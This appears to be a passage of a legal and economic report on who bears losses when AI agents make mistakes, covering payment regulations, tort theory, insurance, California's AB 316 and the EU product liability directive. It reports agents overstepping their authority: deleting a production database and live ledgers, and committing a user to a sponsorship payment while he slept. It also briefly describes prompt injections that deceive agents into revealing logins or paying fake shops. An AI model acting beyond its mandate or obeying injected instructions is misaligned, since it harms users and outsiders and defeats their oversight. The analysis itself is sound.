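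The consumer could argue that the exclusion applies only to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. But an unauthorised transfer must also be started by a "person" other than the consumer, so a transfer started by software may not qualify as unauthorised. A bank could also argue that the consumer gave the login to the agent developer, which is an organisation. That argument would be weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw running on the consumer's own computer, but the bank could then argue that the consumer had used their own software to pay.

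The consumer has a better case when a criminal deceives the agent. Under the CFPB's commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who started it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If a prompt injection tricks the agent into revealing the login and the criminal uses it, the transfer fits this description fairly well. If the criminal only persuades the agent to send the money, the criminal never obtains the login, and the consumer has to argue that the criminal started the transfer through the agent.

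Some bankers' lawyers worry instead that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that this could happen because Regulation E also makes banks correct "errors", including incorrect transfers. A consumer whose agent chose the wrong laptop would struggle to win that argument if the bank sent the exact sum requested to the account requested, because the transfer itself was correct.

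Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But it treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks such authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. However, a consumer can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss.

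Under UK law, an APP scam involves deceiving a consumer into sending a payment, but a consumer whose agent paid a fake shop may never have seen the shop. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from December 2026, argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI and that regulation has not caught up. A regulator could treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its user, but the rule was written with human victims in mind.

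### One $2,000 purchase under each rule

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in the two laptop cases and in a third case, where a thief steals the login from the agent's host and spends the same amount. The buyer in the Article 4A example is the bookkeeping practice, and the amount in the UK example is £2,000.

| Payment and rule | Thief uses the stolen login | Agent buys the wrong laptop | Fake shop deceives the agent |
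|---|---|---|---|
| US business transfer, Article 4A | Practice: $2,000 if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | Practice: $2,000 | Practice: probably $2,000 |
| US consumer transfer, Regulation E | Consumer: up to $50 or $500 if reported in time; bank: the rest | Consumer: $2,000 | Consumer: probably $2,000, unless the transfer counts as unauthorised |
| US consumer credit card, Regulation Z | Consumer: up to $50 | Shop: $2,000 if the dispute succeeds; otherwise the consumer | Shop's side: $2,000 if the dispute succeeds |
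| UK consumer transfer, reimbursement rule | Outside this rule | Consumer: £2,000 | Consumer: up to £100, and each firm at least £950, if the rule applies; otherwise consumer: £2,000 |

Under Article 4A, it may hardly matter whether the practice authorised the particular purchase. The agent uses the practice's login, so the payment passes the bank's check and counts as the practice's. If the bank had ignored a high risk score, the practice could cite *Patco*, but the bank could still win by showing that the owner had authorised the agent to make payments.

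A daily limit of $1,000 would have stopped the purchase under any of these rules if the payment system enforced it. BancorpSouth offered its customers such limits, and Choice declined those too. The Eighth Circuit counted transfer limits as part of the bank's security procedure, but the First Circuit did not.

Under Regulation E, a bank could also argue that the consumer who gets the wrong laptop benefited from the transfer, because they received something of value, and that the transfer therefore can't be unauthorised. Their best hope is a refund from the shop. If they had paid by credit card, they could refuse the laptop and dispute the charge, although Goodwin warns that some consumers will use this right simply because they dislike what the agent chose.

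Card networks' own rules can limit consumers' losses further than the law does. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments and give them extra rights to dispute purchases. A thief's $2,000 purchase on a consumer's card may therefore cost the consumer nothing. Zero liability helps less in the other two cases because it covers only unauthorised payments.

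### What the industry and regulators had said by late 2026

The card networks have focused on proving what the user asked for. Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a consumer's account and to what the consumer has authorised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digital signatures to tie a purchase to the user's stated conditions, which also makes it harder for a prompt injection to change the order. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts that private systems like these will shape disputes well before courts settle the law.

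A signed record would help a consumer who asked for a laptop under $2,000 if the agent bought one for $2,500. It helps less when the instruction left something out. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user didn't specify a longer connection because anyone would assume it. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) distinguishes authorizing an agent to spend from authorizing it to exercise judgment.

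A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November. The bank would then need the agent developer's records to tell whether the agent stayed within its limits, as would a tool provider whose log shows only a token.

Agent developers have accepted less responsibility. OpenAI's terms refer users to their bank for mistaken purchases, but the bank may refuse a refund on the grounds that the user authorised the agent, which leaves the user with a claim against the developer. Goodwin says such disputes remain unresolved and will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Following Visa's rules would probably protect a company from Visa's fines, but not from claims by its own customers.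 Legal fees and arbitration clauses could make even a good claim for a $2,000 loss not worth pursuing.

Large shops can negotiate contracts that pass the cost of disputed purchases to the company providing the agent, but small ones usually can't. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes the division of liability between shops, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved except in straightforward fraud. Goodwin recommends confirming unusual or high-value purchases with the user, though it acknowledges that frequent requests to review terms would make the product less attractive.

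US regulators have offered little detail on agent payments. In January the Consumer Bankers Association found no specific guidance from federal regulators or most states, and thought immediate change unlikely. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, reports that Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as an open problem in September, and that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) signalled that existing law applies. State of AI, a summary site, describes an FTC policy statement from March that covers AI systems but not what consumers can recover after an agent's mistaken purchase. The site also says that no court has ruled on whether giving an agent access triggers Regulation E's exclusion. In October, *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) still described consumers' legal protections as murky.

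American Express has launched a protection scheme for agent purchases, according to State of AI. But agents may also choose how to pay, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that those looking for lower prices could use new payment systems, including ones based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. For example, an agent could save its user $20 on a $2,000 purchase by avoiding a credit card, but leave them with no practical way to recover the $1,980 they paid if the purchase was fraudulent.

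## When moving liability reduces harm and when it only moves the bill

Making a different party pay for an agent's mistakes reduces harm only if someone then takes a precaution they would otherwise have skipped. If nobody does, the agent causes just as much harm and a different party pays for it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in the context of road accidents and defective products. Their models suit AI agents well because several parties can each reduce the risk.

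### Precautions by three parties

Let x, y and z be what the agent developer, the tool provider and the user spend on precautions. Let p(x, y, z) be the probability of harm, which falls as any of them spends more, and let L be the loss if harm occurs. The total cost to everyone is

x + y + z + p(x, y, z)L

This total is lowest when each party spends up to the point where one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by one dollar. For the developer, that means −(∂p/∂x)L = 1, and the same condition holds for y and z. A party whose first dollar would save less than a dollar should spend nothing.

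The right amount of precaution for one party depends on what the others do. If the storage company keeps deleted files for 30 days, the loss from a mistaken deletion (L) shrinks, and checking each deletion beforehand becomes less valuable.

Liability matters because each party considers only its own costs. Suppose a developer could spend $60 on a precaution that would reduce expected losses by $100. It will buy the precaution if it has to pay for all of every loss, but not if it pays only a third, because it would then save just $33. A rule that made each of the three parties pay a fixed third, however careful they had been, would therefore lead all of them to spend too little on precautions.

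### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place each loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a legal test. Under the usual economic test for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, the court instead decides which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it, and that party pays.

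The cheapest cost avoider can differ between failures in one chain of actions. It may be the agent developer for a faulty automated check, the tool provider for a missing undo period, and the bookkeeper for not saying which folders hold live ledgers. The test is harder to apply when two parties must each take a precaution to prevent a loss, because making one party pay for all of it leaves the other with no reason to act.

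### Negligence and strict liability

Brown (1973), *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, presents what *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* describes as the first formal economic model of torts. In the model, an injurer and a victim each choose how much care to take, given what the other does. The injurer takes no care if it is never liable, and the victim takes none if the injurer is always liable.

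Under a negligence rule, the injurer and the victim both take the efficient amount of care, provided the court sets the required standard at that level. The injurer meets the standard because otherwise they would pay for the whole loss. The victim therefore expects to bear any loss that still occurs, and so has reason to be careful too. Strict liability produces the same precautions if a careless victim recovers nothing, but the careful injurer then pays for the remaining accidents. In Brown's model, switching between these two rules changes only who pays for those accidents.

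The result depends on courts knowing how much care is efficient. According to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, even small errors in applying the Hand test substantially distort how much care people take. Courts have little experience deciding how carefully someone should read an agent's approval prompts.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, also considered how much of a risky activity people choose to do. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers don't pay for those accidents, so fares stay too low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises fares to cover the expected losses, so people take fewer taxis.

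The waiter whose bank details leaked is in the pedestrian's position. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate agents' harm to outsiders. In Shavell's model, negligence is inadequate here because the waiter bears the remaining loss and the agent's price never reflects it. Strict liability is better in this case, since the waiter could do almost nothing to prevent the leak. Shavell proves that no liability rule is fully efficient when both sides' activity affects the risk, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so.

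For customers, the best rule depends on what they know about the risk. The table gives Shavell's results for accidents that both the seller and the customer can help prevent.

| What customers know | Seller not liable | Negligence | Strict liability, unless the customer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's risk | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Only the average risk | Sellers take too little care | Efficient | Efficient |
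| They misjudge the risk | Inefficient | Inefficient | Efficient |

The "as is" terms and low liability caps in agent contracts resemble the first column of results. They would work well if the bookkeeper could compare how often each agent deletes the wrong files, because unsafe agents would then lose customers. Without those figures, a developer that spends more on safety finds it hard to charge for it, which is a reason to make developers bear more of their customers' losses.

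Durable goods are an exception. Someone who owns a power mower and knows the seller will pay for any accident has no reason to mow less often. An agent on a flat monthly subscription is similar, because the user pays nothing extra for another session.

### What a check costs and what it saves

The inputs in this example are invented, except the catch rates, which come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. One session in 1,000 contains a dangerous command, which causes a $50,000 loss if it gets through. The expected loss without any check is therefore $50 a session. A session has 100 approval prompts, and the user spends five seconds on each. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, those 500 seconds cost $8.33.

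| Arrangement | Expected loss left | Cost of the user's time | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| User reviews every prompt (catches 13.6%) | $43.20 | $8.33 | $51.53 |
| Automated check (catches 89%) | $5.50 | $0 | $5.50, plus running costs |
| Both | $5.22 | $8.33 | $13.55, plus running costs |

Reviewing the prompts costs the user $8.33 and saves $6.80, so even a user who bears the entire loss would still be slightly better off not reading them. Holding users liable for failing to review would therefore give them little reason to start.

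If the developer bore the loss instead, an automated check would save it $44.50 a session. Moving liability therefore prevents most of the harm if the developer would not otherwise have built the check. If the developer already has one, moving the remaining $5.50 changes only who pays, unless the developer can improve the check for less than the improvement saves.

Anthropic introduced auto mode while its contracts left nearly all such losses with customers, so liability isn't the only reason to build safeguards. The company also had a commercial reason. It reports that, among its Team and Enterprise adopters, people using auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes.

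Small changes to the inputs would make the user's review worthwhile compared with no check. Each row below changes only one input.

| Input | Value in the example | The user's review pays for itself if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a dangerous command | $50,000 | More than about $61,300 |
| Frequency of dangerous commands | 1 in 1,000 sessions | More than about 1 in 816 |
| Share the user catches | 13.6% | More than about 16.7% |
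| Prompts in a session | 100 | 81 or fewer |
| Time spent on each prompt | 5 seconds | Less than about 4.1 seconds |
| Value of the user's time | $60 an hour | Less than about $49 an hour |

Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, which would be just enough, but after 50 prompts they caught 5 per cent, which would be too few.

The automated check's advantage over the user is much harder to reverse. Even a user who caught every dangerous command would spend time worth $8.33, while the check leaves a loss of $5.50. But the check also uses some computing power, which Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users for on several plans, and it sometimes blocks harmless actions. At the 0.4 per cent rate that Anthropic measured on an earlier version, a session of 100 actions would have an average of 0.4 wrong blocks. If each wasted five minutes of the user's time,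 they would cost $2 a session.

Vague instructions could reverse the result. In the deliberately ambiguous tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far, which would leave an expected loss of $40.50. If a bookkeeper who knew which ledgers were live caught half of the bad deletions, the total would be $33.33, including their time, but nobody has measured whether users would catch that many.

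In this example, reviewing every prompt on top of the automated check saves only 28 cents a session, and would be worth the time only if a dangerous command cost about $1.46 million. Spending two minutes on one important prompt costs $2, and would be worth it if it caught 37 per cent of the dangerous commands that the check missed. But the developer would have to know which action to ask about.

### Prices and how much people use agents

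A developer that has to pay for losses will raise its prices, so users may end up paying anyway. With the automated check in place, it would need to add about $5.50 a session, or $110 a month for someone who runs 20 sessions. That user still benefits, because a predictable charge replaces a small chance of losing $50,000.

Even with the higher price, the developer still has a reason to prevent harm. Without the check, it would have to add $50 to the price of each session, and a competitor with a check could undercut it by up to $44.50 minus the cost of running the check. The price also reflects the risk even when customers underestimate it, which is why strict liability does well in the bottom row of Shavell's table.

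A flat subscription weakens this effect. Someone who pays the same amount however often they use the agent will run a session worth $2 to them, even though it adds $5.50 to expected losses. Charging by the session would stop them. A deductible, the part of a loss that the injured party bears, helps only a little. With a $10,000 deductible, the session would cost the user an expected $1.10, so they would still run it.

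Insurers can also charge policyholders according to how much AI they use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers work with model developers to track each policyholder's use.

### Keeping users careful

Full compensation from the developer would create moral hazard here too, because users would have less reason to restrict what the agent can reach. In the bookkeeping example, the restricted key cuts the practice's yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 4 to 1 per cent. Suppose setting up and maintaining the key takes ten hours, at a cost of $600. A practice that expects full compensation gains nothing from that work.

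A $500 deductible would make the restricted key worth only $15 a year to the practice. The deductible would have to be $20,000 to justify $600 of work, and many small firms would struggle to pay that much. Small deductibles encourage quick precautions, such as checking a payee's name, but not laborious ones.

Comparative fault works better here because it penalises the practice specifically for not using a restricted key. If a court would cut the practice's compensation by 30 per cent for using a master key but not for using a restricted one, the restricted key saves the practice 0.04 × $100,000 × 0.30, or $1,200 a year. The practice would then do the $600 of work, provided it knew about the rule and how to set up the key.

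This works because the parties can usually establish afterwards what a key allowed. It is harder to show how carefully someone read a prompt, and holding users liable for clicking "allow" would often punish them for ordinary fatigue. Yao argues that when records are missing, a court should not treat the gap as neutral if the developer or the deploying business controlled the logs.

Jurors may also adjust the percentages of fault they assign to reach a result they consider fair. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue on states where victims who are more than half to blame recover nothing. Juries in those states were less likely than juries elsewhere to assign victims more than half the blame. A user therefore can't rely on the percentage to match the value of the precaution they skipped.

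### Developers and users who cannot pay

A party can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a large judgment may have little effect on a small firm. Suppose a developer with $200,000 in assets faces a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 million loss. The expected harm is $20,000, but the developer's expected bill is only $2,000. A $5,000 precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $10,000 but the developer's expected bill by only $1,000, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this judgment-proofness. A liability cap weakens a rich company's incentive to prevent losses to its customers in the same way.

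Free projects such as OpenClaw can't raise prices to cover liability. Liability might lead their volunteers to stop work, which would reduce harm only if users moved to something safer. Joint and several liability can let the victim collect from a solvent company that shares the liability, such as a tool provider, but it reduces harm only if that company could have helped prevent it.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the injurer's inability to pay and the chance that the injurer is never sued among the factors in choosing between liability and direct safety regulation. Both apply to a leak that spreads small losses among thousands of strangers.

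Insurance can restore some of the missing incentive. An insurer that covered the full $2 million might charge the small developer $20,000 a year, or $10,000 with the precaution, before adding its costs and profit. The developer would then spend $5,000 on the precaution to save $10,000 in premiums. But a firm whose own expected bill is $2,000 has little reason to buy a $20,000 policy, so this usually works only if the law or a large customer requires it.

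### How insurance affects care

Insurance also creates moral hazard. According to *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982), an insurer that knows how its policyholders behave can charge careless firms more. If it doesn't know, it must charge careful and careless firms the same, and can encourage care only by leaving them with part of the loss.

Trout lists ways insurers limit moral hazard, including deductibles, premiums based on each firm's risk, monitoring and conditions of cover. Insurers can also refuse to pay when a customer has broken the policy's terms. Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that affect outsiders, and much less for small losses and product accidents, where market pressure already encourages care. On that view, a policy covering the bookkeeper's deleted ledgers would mainly spread the cost. Trout works for the Artificial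 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, but the company did not fund the research.

Insurers may not yet know enough about agents to price their risks well. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

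### What insurers excluded and offered in 2026

Most agent risk remained in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude it. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports that a study by AIUC estimates these policies could account for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents. Rosanes adds that critics point out AIUC profits if firms buy specialist cover.

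In January, Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes systems able to create text or code, and most agents would meet it.

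State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026). Approval doesn't mean insurers are using the exclusions, and in July a Verisk executive told Insurance Journal that he didn't yet know how many were adopting the new exclusion forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

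The bookkeeping practice might lose little from these exclusions, because general liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter more, because it applies to almost any use of AI and is available for errors and omissions policies, which cover professionals against claims over their work. A practice with that exclusion might have no cover when the restaurant sued over its missed tax deadline.

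Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can do damage with access that its owner gave it. If an agent working as designed makes an expensive decision, some insurers might treat it as a non-cyber event. PocketOS's loss raises this problem because it involved no attack or malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

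Insurers are introducing policies to fill these gaps. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports standalone AI liability cover with limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. In November, the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, available from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says the policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without required approval. The policy may pay for funds the business can't recover, as well as claims by outsiders.

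One of Cowbell's examples is a bookkeeping firm whose agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, with no human review. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, Cowbell considers how a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them. If a restricted key lowered the premium, the practice's ten hours of work would save it money every year, not only after an accident. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

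Insurers differ in how closely they plan to watch their customers. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC ties its cover to a safety standard and audits. Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Testudo, by contrast, promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits". That is easier for customers, but an insurer is less able to reward precautions it knows less about. Testudo also said it would not yet cover AI developers and vendors, so its policies would mainly protect businesses that use other companies' systems.

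Premiums and deductibles don't protect an insurer against many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20,000 loss. It expects to pay $2 million a year, and if the losses are independent it will rarely pay much more than $2.6 million. If the risk is instead a 1 per cent yearly chance that one faulty model update causes the same loss at every firm, the average is still $2 million, but the insurer could owe $200 million in a single year.

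With agents, moving liability comes closer to only moving the bill than it does with most insured risks, because three model developers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at those developers until the industry can measure and spread the risk. A practice with such an exclusion could be covered for its own mistakes with keys and folders, but not for a faulty model update it could not prevent.

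## How present law divides a loss caused by an agent

Courts will mostly judge agents' mistakes under rules written for careless people, dangerous goods and employees who exceed their instructions. If no contract settles the matter, what an injured person can recover depends largely on where they live and what they lost.

### Negligence in the United States

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In an analysis of an AI bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the state's basic rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care", except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness contributed.

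Any party in the chain can be sued, and a court compares each party's conduct with what a reasonable person or firm would have done in its place. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user who did the same can argue that the lapse was ordinary. Using a master key when the service offered a restricted one is harder to excuse.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. A court could likewise hold an agent developer responsible for a permissive default, even if competitors' defaults were no stricter.

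Defendants may also argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which is part of the difficulty Yao sees in applying tort law to agents. Some scholars reply that courts should describe the harm more generally. Anyone could foresee that an agent with permission to delete files would sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if nobody foresaw the loss of these particular ledgers. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but says it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. The general description seems better when a vendor has measured and published its safeguard's miss rate, because that vendor can hardly call a miss unforeseeable.

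A bigger obstacle for many claimants is the economic loss rule. If someone has lost only money, with no injury or property damage, US courts often refuse a negligence claim and limit the parties to the remedies in their contracts. The practice could then recover only what its vendors' terms allow, up to their liability caps.

Outsiders have no such contract, but the rule can bar their claims too. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The restaurant that missed its tax deadline would be in a similar position if it sued the agent developer, although it could still sue the bookkeeper under their contract. Courts make exceptions for a "special relationship", which the Accellion plaintiffs successfully alleged. A claimant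 could also argue that deleted files are damaged property, but courts have not treated data consistently.

### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer with whom they have no contract. Strict liability applies most clearly to manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design. An agent that deletes the wrong files more likely has a design defect. Courts in many states assess design defects much as they assess negligence, by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An undo period or a narrower default could be that alternative.

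US law doesn't clearly treat software as a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product as tangible property sold commercially, but includes other things that reach customers in a similar way. A mass-market app fits that extension better than a system built for one client. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed the claims only so far as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed, and other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

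Product liability wouldn't cover every loss an agent causes. In *East River* (1986), a case about ships' turbines, the US Supreme Court left a buyer's purely economic losses to contract law, and most states apply some version of the same limit to products on land. Someone whose pipes burst and flood the house because an agent turned off the heating therefore has a stronger product claim than a practice that lost its ledgers.

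### When software acts for someone

Agency law binds people to contracts that their agents had authority to make, and an employer is usually liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. Software isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense, but a court can still treat its actions as those of the business that used it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues for this approach because a company shouldn't escape responsibility by replacing a human employee with an AI.

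This approach would let the waiter hold the practice responsible for what its agent did, but it would do little to divide the loss between the practice and its vendors.

The hard cases arise when an agent goes beyond its task. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If a human assistant had made the deal, a court would ask whether the assistant had actual authority to make it or whether the man had given the organisers reason to think so. He had authorised negotiations, which helps the organisers' case, but not a sponsorship.

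For harm to outsiders, Yao applies a distinction from employment law. An employer is usually liable for harm caused by a delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route, but not by one who abandons the round to visit a friend. Yao would shift responsibility towards the developer when an agent drifts from the authorised task without checking with the user. When the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the method, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client generally has less responsibility for a contractor's work because the client doesn't control how it is done.

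The bookkeeper's case falls between these categories because deleting files was part of the task the owner set, but deleting live ledgers was not. The analogy is also weak because a driver who abandons the round can be sued personally, whereas an AI agent has no assets, so a court that excuses the user must find another party to pay. Yao relies partly on strict product liability to hold the developer liable, which again raises the dispute over whether software is a product.

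### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, sets out this rule in California Civil Code section 1714.46.

The ban covers users as well as vendors. If the waiter sued in California, neither the practice nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had published the payroll folder on its own. The California Legislature (2025) clarified in amendments that September that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The developer could therefore argue that the practice had turned off the sandbox, and the practice could argue that the sandbox had failed.

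The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban "narrow but targeted". A defense lawyer can often turn the forbidden argument into a permitted one by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law also gives victims no new right to sue, so they still have to prove negligence or a product defect, and the economic loss rule still applies.

AB 316's ban may not cover some tool providers. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI". A host that hadn't developed, modified or used the agent could arguably still make that argument under the law. But it could still be sued over its own conduct, such as deleting a database immediately with no way to undo it.

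### What the EU's new directive compensates

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or is supplied online as a service. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new rules drop the old 500-euro threshold for property damage, so small losses can qualify.

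The directive protects only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, and only against certain kinds of harm.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| A consumer's family photos, with no backup | Yes |
| The same photos, which the consumer can restore free of charge | Usually none, because there is no financial loss |
| Water damage to a house after an agent turns off the heating | Yes |
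| The practice's client ledgers | No, because they are professional data |
| The waiter's leaked bank details | No, although data-protection law may provide a claim |
| Money spent on the wrong laptop | No, because the loss is purely economic |

The directive treats property and data differently. It excludes property used exclusively for work, so a self-employed bookkeeper can claim for a damaged laptop that they also use at home. But they can't claim for any files on it that they use for work, even if they also use those files privately.

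These limits exclude many of the losses that agents are likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money they lose. Those who lose money must rely on contract, national fault rules or payment law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October about reviving such rules.

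### When an agent is defective in the EU

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them by itself, the European Parliament and Council say that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. They also treat some user mistakes as foreseeable, including those caused by "a lack of concentration". Their example is a person operating machinery, but the description also fits a user answering an agent's fiftieth approval prompt. A developer whose main safeguard is approval by a tired user would have difficulty arguing that the user's inattention was unforeseeable.

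Two other passages matter for agents. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider whether the product failed to prevent it. A consumer could argue that an automated action check is such a product and that it failed, although the developer might reply that the check is only one part of a product with a different purpose.

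Manufacturers are liable for defects that arise after a sale from software updates within their control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. If a model update makes a consumer's agent start deleting the wrong photos, the developer can't avoid liability by proving that the earlier version was sound. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

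### Which companies are liable in the EU

The agent developer is liable as the manufacturer. If a defective model made the agent defective, the model developer can also be liable as a component manufacturer, unless it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design or in the agent developer's instructions. A company that puts its own name on another firm's agent counts as a manufacturer too.

Tool providers' liability is harder to determine. A digital service can count as a component of a product if the product needs the service for one of its functions. The agent developer is responsible for that component only if it supplied the service, agreed to the connection or presented the service as part of the product. Making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand isn't enough. So if a consumer connects a storage service through MCP, the agent developer may not be liable for a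 defect in that service. The storage company could still be liable if its software counts as a product and was defective.

Online marketplaces are less exposed to liability. A marketplace that lets consumers buy add-ons from traders can be liable if it leads them to think that the add-on is supplied by the marketplace itself or by a trader under its control. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or the add-on's own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

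The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project such as OpenClaw could rely on this exemption if it operates non-commercially. Charging for the software would make the supply commercial. So would taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the project used the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A firm that builds the free software into a paid agent is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers are not.

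### Careless users, attackers and contracts in the EU

A court may reduce or refuse a victim's compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. A consumer who switched off every restriction on an agent could likewise lose some or all of their compensation. The text sets no percentages, so a national court has to decide how much to deduct for a careless click.

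An attacker's fault doesn't reduce the compensation a developer owes for a defective agent. If a prompt injection exploits a defect and the agent deletes a consumer's photos, the developer owes the consumer the full amount unless the consumer was also at fault. The developer can try to recover it from the attacker. The consumer still has to show that the agent was less safe than the public could expect, and the developer will argue that nobody can expect complete protection against prompt injection.

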